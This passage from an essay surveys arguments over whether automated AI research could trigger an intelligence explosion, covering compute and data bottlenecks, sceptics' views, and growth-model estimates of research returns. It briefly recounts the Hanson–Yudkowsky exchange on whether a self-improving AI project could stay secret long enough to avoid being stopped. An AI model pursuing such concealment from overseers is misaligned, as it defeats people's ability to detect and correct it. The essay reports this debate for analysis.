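However, software progress and computing power growing together does not show that one depended on the other. Money and talent came into AI over the same period, which could have increased both the supply of chips and the number of good ideas. Better software also gives companies a reason to buy more hardware, so software progress may have caused some of the growth in computing power. The comparison with other areas of software is stronger evidence than this correlation, but it has the same weakness, because a field that attracts investment gets more researchers as well as more chips.

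The transformer is better evidence that software progress depends partly on compute, because it helps most in big training runs. It shows that compute can determine which ideas are useful, but not how much software progress would remain if compute stopped growing.

Erdil and Barnett also point out that programming libraries and AI coding tools have already automated much of the programming in research without causing an explosion. Davidson's formula would predict this too, because partial automation brings only modest gains while people still do the remaining work. The history is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if AI did all of the work. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that the evidence is poor overall and that they cannot rule out an explosion, but they consider it unlikely.

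### Automating the wider economy

If software progress depends on more chips, AI can remove the bottleneck only by helping to make them. That would mean using AI throughout the semiconductor industry, and probably among its suppliers elsewhere in the economy. Erdil and Barnett therefore expected a "general automation explosion", in which growth accelerates because AI does a wide range of ordinary work.

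They estimated that research and development accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. Investment in capital, such as machinery, accounts for about half, and much of the rest comes from better management, learning on the job and similar sources. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. An AI that could do any job would therefore create most of its value outside research, and the resulting economic growth could fund more computing power.

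These figures are a better guide to where AI will make money than to how fast AI will improve. They describe the effects of ordinary amounts of research, and a sudden thousandfold increase in one field could have very different results. A company might also automate its own research first because it expects a better model to earn more later. Anthropic's spending fits this pattern, since most of its compute already goes to training, research and internal use.

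Erdil and Barnett's other reason to expect broad automation first is that research jobs need more than reasoning. They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that AI could do only six by reasoning alone. Others involve handling tissue samples or operating laboratory equipment. An AI that could do the entire job could probably do most other jobs as well.

Medical research is an imperfect comparison, since AI research doesn't need a laboratory. The argument still partly holds, because an AI researcher also has to manage long projects and coordinate with colleagues, and those skills would be useful in many office jobs.

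Erdil made a similar case with Tamay Besiroglu in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 interview with Patel. Erdil expected it to take about three decades before AI could do everything a remote worker does, and Besiroglu was slightly more optimistic. Both thought an intelligence explosion implausible, but they expected the economy eventually to double every year or two. They had recently left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they had a commercial interest in broad automation. Patel was an investor in the company.

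Epoch AI also leaves open whether progress will stay tied to compute. In *AI in 2030*, it argues that current growth in compute, investment and energy use can probably continue until 2030, but it names substantial automation of research and development as one of the most credible reasons progress might depart from the trend.

### What would count as a win

"Fast" and "gradual" are matters of degree, and people who use these words are often predicting different things. Hanson expected the next great change in the economy to bring growth that doubled output in as little as a month. He would still have won his argument with Yudkowsky if many companies had contributed to that growth and traded the results. Yudkowsky said his core argument would still hold if self-improvement took two years instead of a week, provided that one system pulled away from everyone else. Hanson replied that if outsiders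 could see such a system after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could stay secret for that long.

Christiano would win if world output doubled in four years before it first doubled in one, even if the one-year doubling followed immediately. Erdil and Barnett expect several waves of automation to displace large numbers of workers before AI brings explosive progress in science or medicine. A sudden burst of progress from an AI company while most people's jobs had hardly changed would be strong evidence against their view.

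If AI went from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it in three years, while the supply of chips also grew rapidly, this would not settle Eth and Davidson's claim about software, because both sides could say they had expected it. A company whose compute stayed flat after it fully automated its research would provide a clearer test. Continued acceleration would favour a software-driven explosion, while a brief jump followed by a slowdown would favour the view that progress depends on compute.

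## The case that intelligence cannot replace contact with the world

Some sceptics argue that, even with more chips, a far better mind would still have to learn about the world through experiments, experience and other people, and that thinking faster does little to speed up any of these. On this view, AI might improve quickly at some tasks without greatly speeding up progress in medicine, manufacturing and most of the economy.

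### Thinking and experimenting

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, attacked what he called "thinkism" in a 2008 essay. He meant the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems on its own, and he was answering people who expected a superhuman AI to defeat ageing soon after it appeared. As the blog post *Kevin Kelly on Thinkism* summarises him, nobody can solve problems just by thinking about them, so a very smart AI could not think its way to taking over the world. His argument has three premises:

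1. Reasoning alone cannot reveal how nature works, so researchers also need experiments.
2. Many experiments take a fixed time, because they depend on natural processes such as the growth of cells.
3. Greater intelligence does not speed up those processes.

Kelly concluded that the world would often set the pace of a superhuman AI's discoveries.

The premises are plausible, but they limit only how quickly each experiment can finish, not how many experiments a discovery needs. If a laboratory tests possible drugs one at a time, each test takes six months, and the twentieth drug works, the search takes ten years. A researcher who chose better and found the drug on the fourth try would need two years, or six months if the four tests ran at once. Kelly's argument therefore sets a minimum time for a discovery, but that minimum may be far shorter than the time people take now.

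### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, went further in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He denied that anyone could make a mind arbitrarily intelligent while leaving its surroundings as they were. In outline, he argued:

1. Intelligence is always skill at particular problems in a particular environment. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days.
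2. Most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have had little to work with.
3. Systems that already improve themselves run into bottlenecks and progress roughly steadily. Science is the closest example, and physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before.
4. So better AI would add to the slow self-improvement of civilisation without setting off an explosion.

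Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, draw a related distinction between intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, and "techne", a broader ability to solve problems using things such as tools. They note that human intelligence has not changed much, which suggests that people owe most of their growing power to techne.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had supported his first premise with the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that this average includes worlds with no patterns at all, and ours has many. He illustrated the point with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives:

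probability of heads on the next toss = (*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that a coin will land heads by adding one to the number of heads seen so far and dividing by the number of tosses plus two. Before any tosses, the estimate is one half. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it is 151/227, or about two thirds. The rule can learn to predict a coin with any bias, whereas a rule that always answers 73% works only for coins with that bias. A person is more general still, because they would also notice if a coin strictly alternated between heads and tails. One method can therefore be more general than another in a world with patterns, even if no method works in every conceivable world.

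This defeats Chollet's use of the theorem but leaves him a weaker claim, that any learner needs some experience. Laplace's rule, for example, is useless until somebody tosses the coin. Yudkowsky accepted this claim but objected to the inference that a learner needs so much experience that it slows everything down. An AI might need three days of experience, while Chollet's argument requires the figure to be closer to three decades.

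His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself and became far better than any human player. The example is weaker than it looks because the rules of Go fit into a short program, so a computer can play millions of games and determine for certain who won each one. Nobody has an equally accurate simulator of a cell or a company.

Yudkowsky also challenged the idea that self-improving systems always settle into steady progress. His counterexample was the world economy, which has grown exponentially despite many bottlenecks because people found ways around them. He broadly agreed that science had recently advanced at a steady rate, but blamed human bureaucracies, which he did not expect to hold back a single unified AI. He gave no evidence for this in his reply, and steady progress could equally mean that discoveries are getting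 harder to make.

### From a capability to its use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main obstacles come later, between a new capability and its effects. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. They divide the path from invention to impact into four stages. The examples below come from Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*.

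| Stage | Example | What can slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| New methods and capabilities | a large language model | unsolved research problems |
| Products | an AI code editor | turning a capable model into something useful |
| Early adoption | individuals making simple apps | the time people need to learn new tools |
| Adaptation | extreme personalisation | changes to organisations and laws |

The last two stages depend on people and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, note that air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Their evidence about individual users is more mixed. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, hardly anyone was using them. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began switching to them automatically. People had been slow to change their habits, but automatic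 switching made much of that change unnecessary.

Slow adoption can also hold back the technology itself. Narayanan uses self-driving cars to illustrate how AI must now learn by doing. A company needs experience on real roads to make its cars safer, but it cannot responsibly put many cars on the road until they are safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude that recursive self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence. They argue that AI can improve its own technical design, but that many of the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside that design.

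The inference is strongest for AI's effects on the wider economy. The post *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* separates those effects from improvement in the models themselves, which may be much faster. A software-driven explosion needs only one adopter, the company that builds the AI, which does not have to wait for hospitals or airports to change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code volume is a poor measure of progress, but the increase shows that adoption inside an AI company can be fast.

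Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. In a May 2026 newsletter post, they also acknowledged that an attacker can do harm with AI without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. So a sudden jump in capability could matter before most institutions had adapted to it. The LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* similarly argues that gradual early effects do not show that AI will follow the path of earlier technologies.

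In September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI was doing, Narayanan applied the argument to AI research itself. He pointed to programming, where many teams now have AI write almost all of their code but ship software only moderately faster and still need engineers. He expects the same in research. People can hand AI the work they understand well enough to specify, but they will keep the essential, hard-to-define "interstitial" work between those tasks. He also warned that researchers who use similar models may come to have similar ideas, so that the field learns less even though each researcher produces more.

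If people keep the interstitial work, they will limit how fast AI companies can go. Narayanan welcomes this as a way to stay in control. But his prediction is about whether AI research will be fully automated, and we can infer little from it about how fast progress would be if AI systems could do the interstitial work too.

### Intelligence as a social process

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, a short paper in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that intelligence has always been a property of groups, and they reject the idea of one mind rising above everyone else. Earlier "intelligence explosions", they argue, came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, which let each generation build on the last, and writing, which let institutions outlive their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economy he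 served, but the accounting system was, in their terms, functionally more intelligent than he was. AI models learn from the written record of this social activity, so Evans and colleagues expect the next explosion to come from many AI systems and people working together, with intelligence growing "like a city".

Evans and colleagues also have experimental evidence from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before answering. The reasoning often resembled a debate between several people. When the researchers encouraged this kind of conversation, the models became more accurate on hard problems. Models also became more conversational when their training rewarded only correct answers.

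The historical claim does not fit every case. Evans and colleagues say that none of the earlier intelligence explosions was an upgrade to individual brains. One of their examples is primate intelligence, which grew with the size of social groups. But the work by Robin Dunbar that they cite links larger groups to larger brains, so individual brains improved as well.

Their experiment also shows that a useful debate can happen inside one model. If so, a society of AI systems could form in a data centre without any people in it. Yudkowsky of MIRI had already made this point against Chollet in 2017, when he wrote that it matters little whether a system is one agent or a hundred if it pursues its goals coherently. Evans and colleagues expect people to remain part of the system, but the fact that intelligence is social does not guarantee this. They challenge the idea of a single dominant mind more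 effectively than the idea of rapid acceleration, and they even suggest that an intelligence explosion has already begun.

Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gives a reason why a society of AI copies might not be enough for self-improvement. A system can improve only if something distinguishes better results from worse ones and something supplies new ideas. At present, people choose the goals and design many of the tests, so the "self" that improves is a model together with its developers. Today's AI agents are mostly copies with the same training, and Salvaggio expects that, left alone, they would converge on the same tasks and ideas.

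The comparison with a microphone leaves out the experiments. When an automated researcher trains a new model, the test score depends on how the model performs, whatever the researcher expected, so it can show that the whole group is wrong. Developers can also combine different models or instruct copies to pursue different ideas. Salvaggio accepts that developers could build enough variety into the system, but he considers this very different from setting a swarm of agents to work on tasks that a computer can grade.

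### What limits the value of extra intelligence

Amodei stood between these sceptics and those who expect an explosion to transform everything within months. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed asking how much extra intelligence helps with a problem when other things are also in short supply, and he named five limiting factors.

| Limiting factor | Example |
|---|---|
| The speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at their own pace, so experiments on them take time. |
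| The need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict the motion of three orbiting bodies far ahead in the general case, because tiny errors grow. |
| Constraints from people | Regulation and public fear have held back nuclear power. |
| Physical laws | Nothing can travel faster than light. |

Amodei agreed with Kelly that intelligence would at first run into these limits constantly, but he expected AI to find ways around many of them over time. For example, it might develop laboratory methods to answer questions that now require experiments on live animals. He guessed that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

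The estimate is a judgement by the head of a company that sells AI, and he did not derive it from a model. The list is useful because it replaces a general claim about intelligence with questions whose answers differ by field. A mathematician needs little new data, while someone testing a treatment for ageing may have to wait years for the patients to age.

### Experiments that run on computers

Believers in a software-driven explosion mainly reply that AI experiments need compute but no laboratory. They can accept that knowledge comes from experiments, because automated researchers could train a model, measure its performance and decide what to try next without contact with the world outside the data centre.

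A simulated cell is only as accurate as biologists' knowledge of real cells, so they eventually have to check it against a living one. AI researchers, by contrast, can experiment on a real language model on a computer, even if it is a small one. A small model may not behave like a much larger one, but researchers can find out by training the larger one, which also happens on a computer.

The time an AI experiment takes is not fixed by nature either. Better software can shorten a training run, and a company can run many small experiments at once. Kelly's second premise therefore does not hold for most AI research, and automated researchers could directly reach most of the environment that Chollet considered essential.

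In 2017, Yudkowsky tested this reply by imagining AI researchers who could think 1,000 times faster and had computers, but could not run new experiments in physics or biology. If brains had never been an important bottleneck in AI research, as Chollet claimed, progress would continue at its old speed, which Yudkowsky found very hard to believe. The researchers would have to choose smaller experiments that finished sooner, so he suggested that progress might be 50 times faster instead of 1,000. By comparison, he guessed that giving ordinary researchers processors 1,000 times as fast would speed them up at most fivefold.

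Both numbers are guesses, and a shortage of chips for experiments, rather than of laboratories, could make the first one much lower. The need for physical experiments mainly limits what AI could do for medicine or manufacturing, and has much less effect on how fast AI software could improve.

### What computers can check

The reply assumes that progress inside the data centre would produce a broadly capable system. Sceptics answer that an AI which improves only on computers may become good only at tasks whose results computers can check.

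Recent training methods make this a serious concern. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems in mathematics and programming, and training strengthens whatever led to answers that a program marks as correct. Salvaggio credits this method with much of the recent improvement in both fields, but argues that these gains do not show progress in the other abilities that self-improvement needs. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled has the same limit, since *Iron Makes Iron* reports that it applies to "well-specified tasks".

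Tom Reed, a former researcher at the institute GovAI, thinks this would slow the software loop itself. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he argues that AI research requires many skills that people learn through experience, such as judging which ideas are promising, coordinating several projects and running huge computing clusters. Much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done yet. Even a system that learned more from each example would still need examples, and Reed describes what collecting them might involve at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. In his scenario, even if every employee wore a camera and explained their work aloud, developers would need months of recordings, and their first attempt to use them would fail. He thinks such delays could stretch an explosion over several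 more years.

Reed's point about judgement is more relevant to a software-driven explosion than the example of TSMC, because such an explosion by definition uses existing chips. But researchers get much of their judgement from seeing which experiments succeed, and automated researchers could learn the same way if they had enough compute. It would be harder for them to learn whether a new model was useful outside the company, because experiments in the data centre could not fully show that.

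Davidson told Transformer that he expects AI to overcome the shortage of data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, with a tiny fraction of the data that the self-driving car company Waymo needed, which he takes to show that far more efficient learning is possible. If automated researchers found a comparable method, and it worked for law, video games and drug discovery, he thinks it would probably work elsewhere too, and a small number of tasks made by people might be enough to confirm this. The example does show that such learning is possible, but a teenager starting driving lessons has already spent more than 15 years moving around in the physical world.

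For now, AI companies still buy a great deal of human expertise. Transformer puts their spending on outside data at billions of dollars a year. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, which builds simulated environments for training AI, says a shortage of experts limits how fast such companies can work. His own company needs people skilled at attacking AI systems, and few are available to hire. Patel, who was still a sceptic when the article appeared, thought models would need enormous numbers of examples from human experts in every field.

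invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, describes how this works in finance. To automate one kind of company buyout, a data firm hires a specialist, who builds a realistic set of documents and spreadsheets and defines what counts as success. An AI model then practises there. AI agents can increasingly help to build these environments, for instance by interviewing the specialist, so the process may become much faster. But invertedpassion still expects the resulting superintelligence to be "jagged", with great strength in some areas and weakness in others.

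## Whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI researchers multiply

After full automation, AI progress would keep accelerating only if the automated workforce grew faster than new ideas became harder to find. Economists have asked a similar question about economic growth since the 1990s, and most forecasts of a software-driven intelligence explosion use the model they developed.

### The growth model

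The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995 to explain growth in the productivity of whole economies. For AI software, Chan and colleagues write it as:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

*A* is software quality, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and *E* is research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much a larger workforce speeds up progress at a given moment. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and a workforce improves its software by 10% a year, the same workforce will improve it by only 5% a year once the software is twice as good.

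While people do the research, *E* depends on how many of them a company can hire. Full automation makes it depend on *A* instead:

1. Suppose software quality means inference efficiency. Doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so E = kA, where *k* is a constant.
2. Putting kA in place of *E* gives dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).
3. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality, k^λ × A^(λ − β).

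If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. Researchers usually combine them into a ratio, r = λ/β, and progress keeps accelerating only if r is above 1.

More directly, the ratio r is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the earlier illustration of Good's argument, each machine was twice as good as the last. When each improvement was one and a half times as hard as the one before, r was about 1.7 and progress accelerated, but when each was three times as hard, r was about 0.6 and progress slowed.

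Step 1 is less certain if the gains are in training efficiency, because the company then gets better researchers instead of more of them. Chan and colleagues assume the improvement is equivalent to adding a proportional number of researchers, and acknowledge that this is questionable. The equation also leaves out compute and data. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, reach the same condition when labour can easily replace compute, but a much stricter one when it cannot.

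*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses *r* for a different quantity, so its values of *r* are not comparable with the ones here. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses *r* for λ/β, reduced to account for the role of compute in research.

### From 4.5 months to a few weeks

To see how quickly progress might accelerate, Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. This makes r about 1.39. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of software quality makes progress 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

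If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next two take 3.4 and 2.6 months. Progress is ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, which take roughly 17 months in total. Progress that would have taken a year at the original pace would then take about five weeks.

The table compares this example with two of the author's own calculations, which use the same formula and the same first doubling.

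| Case | λ | β | r | Second doubling | Ninth doubling | Progress is ten times as fast after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 3.4 months | 0.5 months | 17 months |
| λ capped at 1, same r | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 3.7 months | 1.0 month | 23 months |
| Lower λ, same β | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 5.2 months | 13.6 months | never |

In the last case, nine doublings take about 75 months, and by then progress has slowed to just over a quarter of its original pace. So a fall in r from about 1.4 to 0.8 turns an explosion into a long slowdown.

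In the first case, the author calculates that the doublings would take only about 19 months in total, however many there were. The formula therefore reaches infinity about two months after progress becomes ten times as fast, so something the model leaves out would have to slow progress before then.

These calculations start from today's pace of progress, but full automation would probably cause an immediate jump in that pace. Software could then improve a great deal even if r were below 1, which rules out self-sustaining acceleration. In an example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year.

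### Why a λ above 1 is suspect

A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. Larger teams can specialise, but they also duplicate more work. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a review that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort across many earlier estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) assumes that λ is at most 1. Davidson and Houlden use a median of 0.6 for researchers working in parallel.

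One possible reason for the high estimate is that compute grew along with the number of researchers, so the calculation attributes some of the effects of compute to the researchers. Another is that λ and β are hard to estimate individually from the data. Values of 1.40 and 1.01 fit a long, steady trend no better than values half as large, because both pairs have the same ratio.

The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference between them determines how quickly. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed at 1.39, progress would take about 37 months to become ten times as fast, by the author's calculation. The estimate of 17 months could therefore be far too short even if r is 1.39.

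### How researchers estimate r

Researchers do not have to wait for full automation to estimate r, because people have been improving software for decades. In the model, software quality can grow at a steady rate only if the growing workforce exactly offsets the rising difficulty of the work. That happens when λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of software quality. Rearranging gives:

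r = growth rate of software quality ÷ growth rate of research effort

Forethought makes a rough calculation of this kind for algorithms in general. The typical family of algorithms became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems. Programming jobs and computer science degrees, used here as a proxy for research effort, grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4. Forethought warns against relying on this figure because most programmers do not work on new algorithms.

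*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, made the method well known. It compared research effort with progress in the American economy as a whole and in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and medicine. For the whole economy, it found an r of about 0.32, according to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*. At that value, a doubling of research effort goes with only about a 25% rise in productivity. If AI software were like the rest of the economy, a software-driven explosion would not last.

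It may be very different. Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. The table gives their central estimates, the figure for the whole economy, and Davidson's earlier estimates for hardware.

| Field | What stands for research effort | What stands for progress | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | research spending, adjusted for wages | productivity | 0.32 |
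| Computer chess | tests of proposed changes | computing time needed for a given strength | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | authors of papers | efficiency of the software | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | authors of papers | training efficiency | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | authors of papers | amount of practice needed | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability | authors of papers | efficiency of the software | 3.5 |
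| Graphics chips | research spending | cost of computing | about 5 |
| Computing hardware in general | research spending | cost of computing | about 7 |

Linear programming finds the best way to allocate limited resources, and Boolean satisfiability programs check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Forethought thinks the hardware figures may be somewhat too high.

The chess estimate has the best data. Stockfish is a free chess program whose developers test each proposed change and record how much stronger it makes the program. Erdil and colleagues converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and used the number of tests to measure research effort. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the difference from 1 could be due to chance.

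For the other four kinds of software, they had only an average rate of progress over several years. They began with a wide range of plausible values for r and narrowed it using that one number. All four central estimates came out above 1, but none of the results was statistically significant. With a single data point, they also could not check whether the model fits.

Better data might not settle the matter. Erdil and colleagues found that the available measures of research effort often explained progress no better than a model in which effort had no effect. This doesn't show that research is useless, because effort and progress both tend to rise smoothly, which makes it hard to tell whether one causes the other.

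Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced newer estimates for AI in 2025, which Chan and colleagues use. The central values range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. These intervals reflect uncertainty within the model, but not the possibility that the model or the measurements are wrong.

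### Which way the errors point

All the estimates for AI come from years when compute was growing rapidly, and some of the gains, such as those from the transformer, may have depended on that growth. If so, the estimates of r would be too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips. Ho and Whitfill have proposed experiments to separate the two effects.

Measuring research effort by the number of published authors could make estimates of r too high or too low. A new field starts with few people, so its authors may multiply much faster than researchers in the neighbouring fields whose ideas it borrows. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a technique from image recognition. Leaving out slower-growing neighbours overstates the growth in research effort, which makes the estimate of r too low. But author counts also miss company researchers who do not publish. If their numbers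 grew faster than the number of published authors, the estimate would be too high.

Measuring effort by spending has other drawbacks. When a field already employs most of the suitable people, part of any budget increase goes to raising their pay instead of funding more research, so r comes out too low unless the calculation corrects for wages. Spending also covers equipment, so an estimate based on total spending describes what happens when labour and equipment both increase. If only labour increased, r would be lower.

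Sometimes researchers cannot find a suitable measure. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of artificial light, but the decline depended on research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, among other things, and they could not measure all the relevant work. Measuring the research behind AI is similarly difficult because AI progress draws on mathematics, programming tools and many other fields.

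The measures of progress also fit the theory poorly. The derivation works best for inference efficiency, but most of the AI estimates measure training efficiency. Nobody knows whether r is similar for both, so the estimates could be too high or too low. The reinforcement learning figure fits even less well because it measures how much practice a system needs.

Most estimates of r leave out new abilities and the improvements that developers make after the main training run, and both omissions lower the estimates. Forethought thinks each omission could justify up to doubling the estimate. Its best guess for r was between 1 and 4 before it allowed for fixed hardware, and between 0.5 and 2 afterwards.

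Davidson and Houlden tried to correct for these errors one at a time, starting from the estimate for computer vision.

| Step | Estimate of r after the step |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Count the extra ability that better training provides | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training | 4 |
| Allow for experiments without growing compute | 3 |
| Allow for the lack of new, larger scales of hardware | 1.7 |
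| Allow for worsening returns as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

For the first correction, Davidson and Houlden doubled the estimate. Small machine-learning experiments had suggested that a doubling of training efficiency was worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of researchers, and studies of human productivity had suggested about 2.5. The correction for hardware scale relies on two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every 9 months, but OpenAI, which measured progress at a fixed level of ability, found that it doubled every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiplied r by 9/16. For the last correction, they assumed that r would fall steadily to zero as software approached its limits, and they subtracted 0.5 to account for progress up to 2030.

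The resulting median is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that progress would at first accelerate after full automation.

Their median depends heavily on a few judgements. Without the first correction, the same steps would give about 0.6, by the author's calculation. Starting from the chess estimate instead would give about 0.7. Davidson and Houlden consider the computer vision data the best available, whereas Epoch AI gives more weight to chess. Computer vision is closer to today's AI, but chess has much better measurements. The choice between them is enough to move r across 1.

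Even an accurate estimate of r might not apply during an explosion. Economists have mostly tested the model on growth of a few per cent a year, but an automated workforce might double within months or weeks. The equation implies that an unlimited workforce would make unlimited progress at once, so it probably overestimates progress when the workforce grows very quickly.

Forethought argues that similar patterns have lasted a long time in other technologies. For example, the costs of transistors and solar panels fell by a fairly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, through several tenfold increases. This is some reason to expect steady returns as AI software improves. But those increases took decades, so they provide little evidence about how well researchers could work if their numbers doubled every few weeks.

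### More researchers or better ones

The basic model treats research labour as a single quantity, so it cannot allow for the possibility that no number of mediocre researchers could replace a genius.

Tadepalli's model avoids this problem by separating two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, people eventually hold up the work that AI cannot do. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same compute over more tasks without gaining any researchers. Progress keeps accelerating only if both of these quantities are above 1:

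efficiency returns = λη ÷ β

capability returns = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ) × β)

When the overall level of AI technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra work on one research task can make up for too little on another. If η is 1, efficiency returns equal r in the model Chan and colleagues use.

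Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. At that value, halving the share of tasks that only people can do raises the maximum amount of research about sixfold, by the author's calculation. Davidson's 2023 estimates imply a two- to eightfold increase. In the model, automation is never complete, but progress can accelerate without limit if the remaining human share shrinks fast enough.

Tadepalli took the rate of efficiency progress from earlier studies. For capability, he used METR's measure of the longest tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, where a task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. That length has doubled every four to seven months. He combined this trend with an assumption about how many research tasks are longer than AI systems can yet handle to estimate how quickly the human share of the work might shrink.

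His central estimate is 3.45 for capability returns (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) but only 1.07 for efficiency returns (0.45 to 2.52). When he ran the model many times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of them.

The 49% figure is incomplete as a forecast because the model leaves out the compute a company needs for experiments and training. If a shortage of compute held back either one, an explosion would be less likely. The capability estimate also assumes that AI will keep progressing to longer tasks at the recent rate. That trend was measured on well-specified tasks and might not hold for the loosely defined work that Narayanan expects people to keep.

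The rate of efficiency progress affects the result most. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of runs with the slowest progress, but occurred in 85% of runs in the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of this rate differ by about a factor of ten. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

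AI companies have much of the information that could narrow the range. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring the companies to report the pace of their efficiency gains. To estimate r, researchers would also need to know how the companies divide their research budgets among people, compute for experiments and compute for running automated researchers.

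## Whether more research labour can make up for fixed computing power

For an explosion to happen on fixed hardware, r must be above 1 and automated researchers must be able to turn their extra work into progress without extra chips. AI researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a new idea will help, so they train one model with the change and one without it, then compare them. A full-size test would need as much computing power as a final training run, so most tests use much smaller models.

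Results from small models can mislead. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues worked out a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger network and more data. The rule worked well at the sizes they tested, but it wasted more and more compute as models grew, and a 2022 study known as Chinchilla replaced it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) list the small size of the tested models among the causes of the error, along with flaws in the method, such as leaving some parameters out of the count. More careful researchers might have caught the flaws in the method with no extra compute. Labour can therefore replace some compute, but how much is disputed.

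### A formula with a ceiling

Economists often describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*K* is research compute, *L* is research labour, and *Y* is the effective research input they produce together. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and the exponent ρ (rho) sets how well one can replace the other. In the examples below, *K*, *L* and *Y* all start at 1, and compute and labour have equal weights of 0.5.

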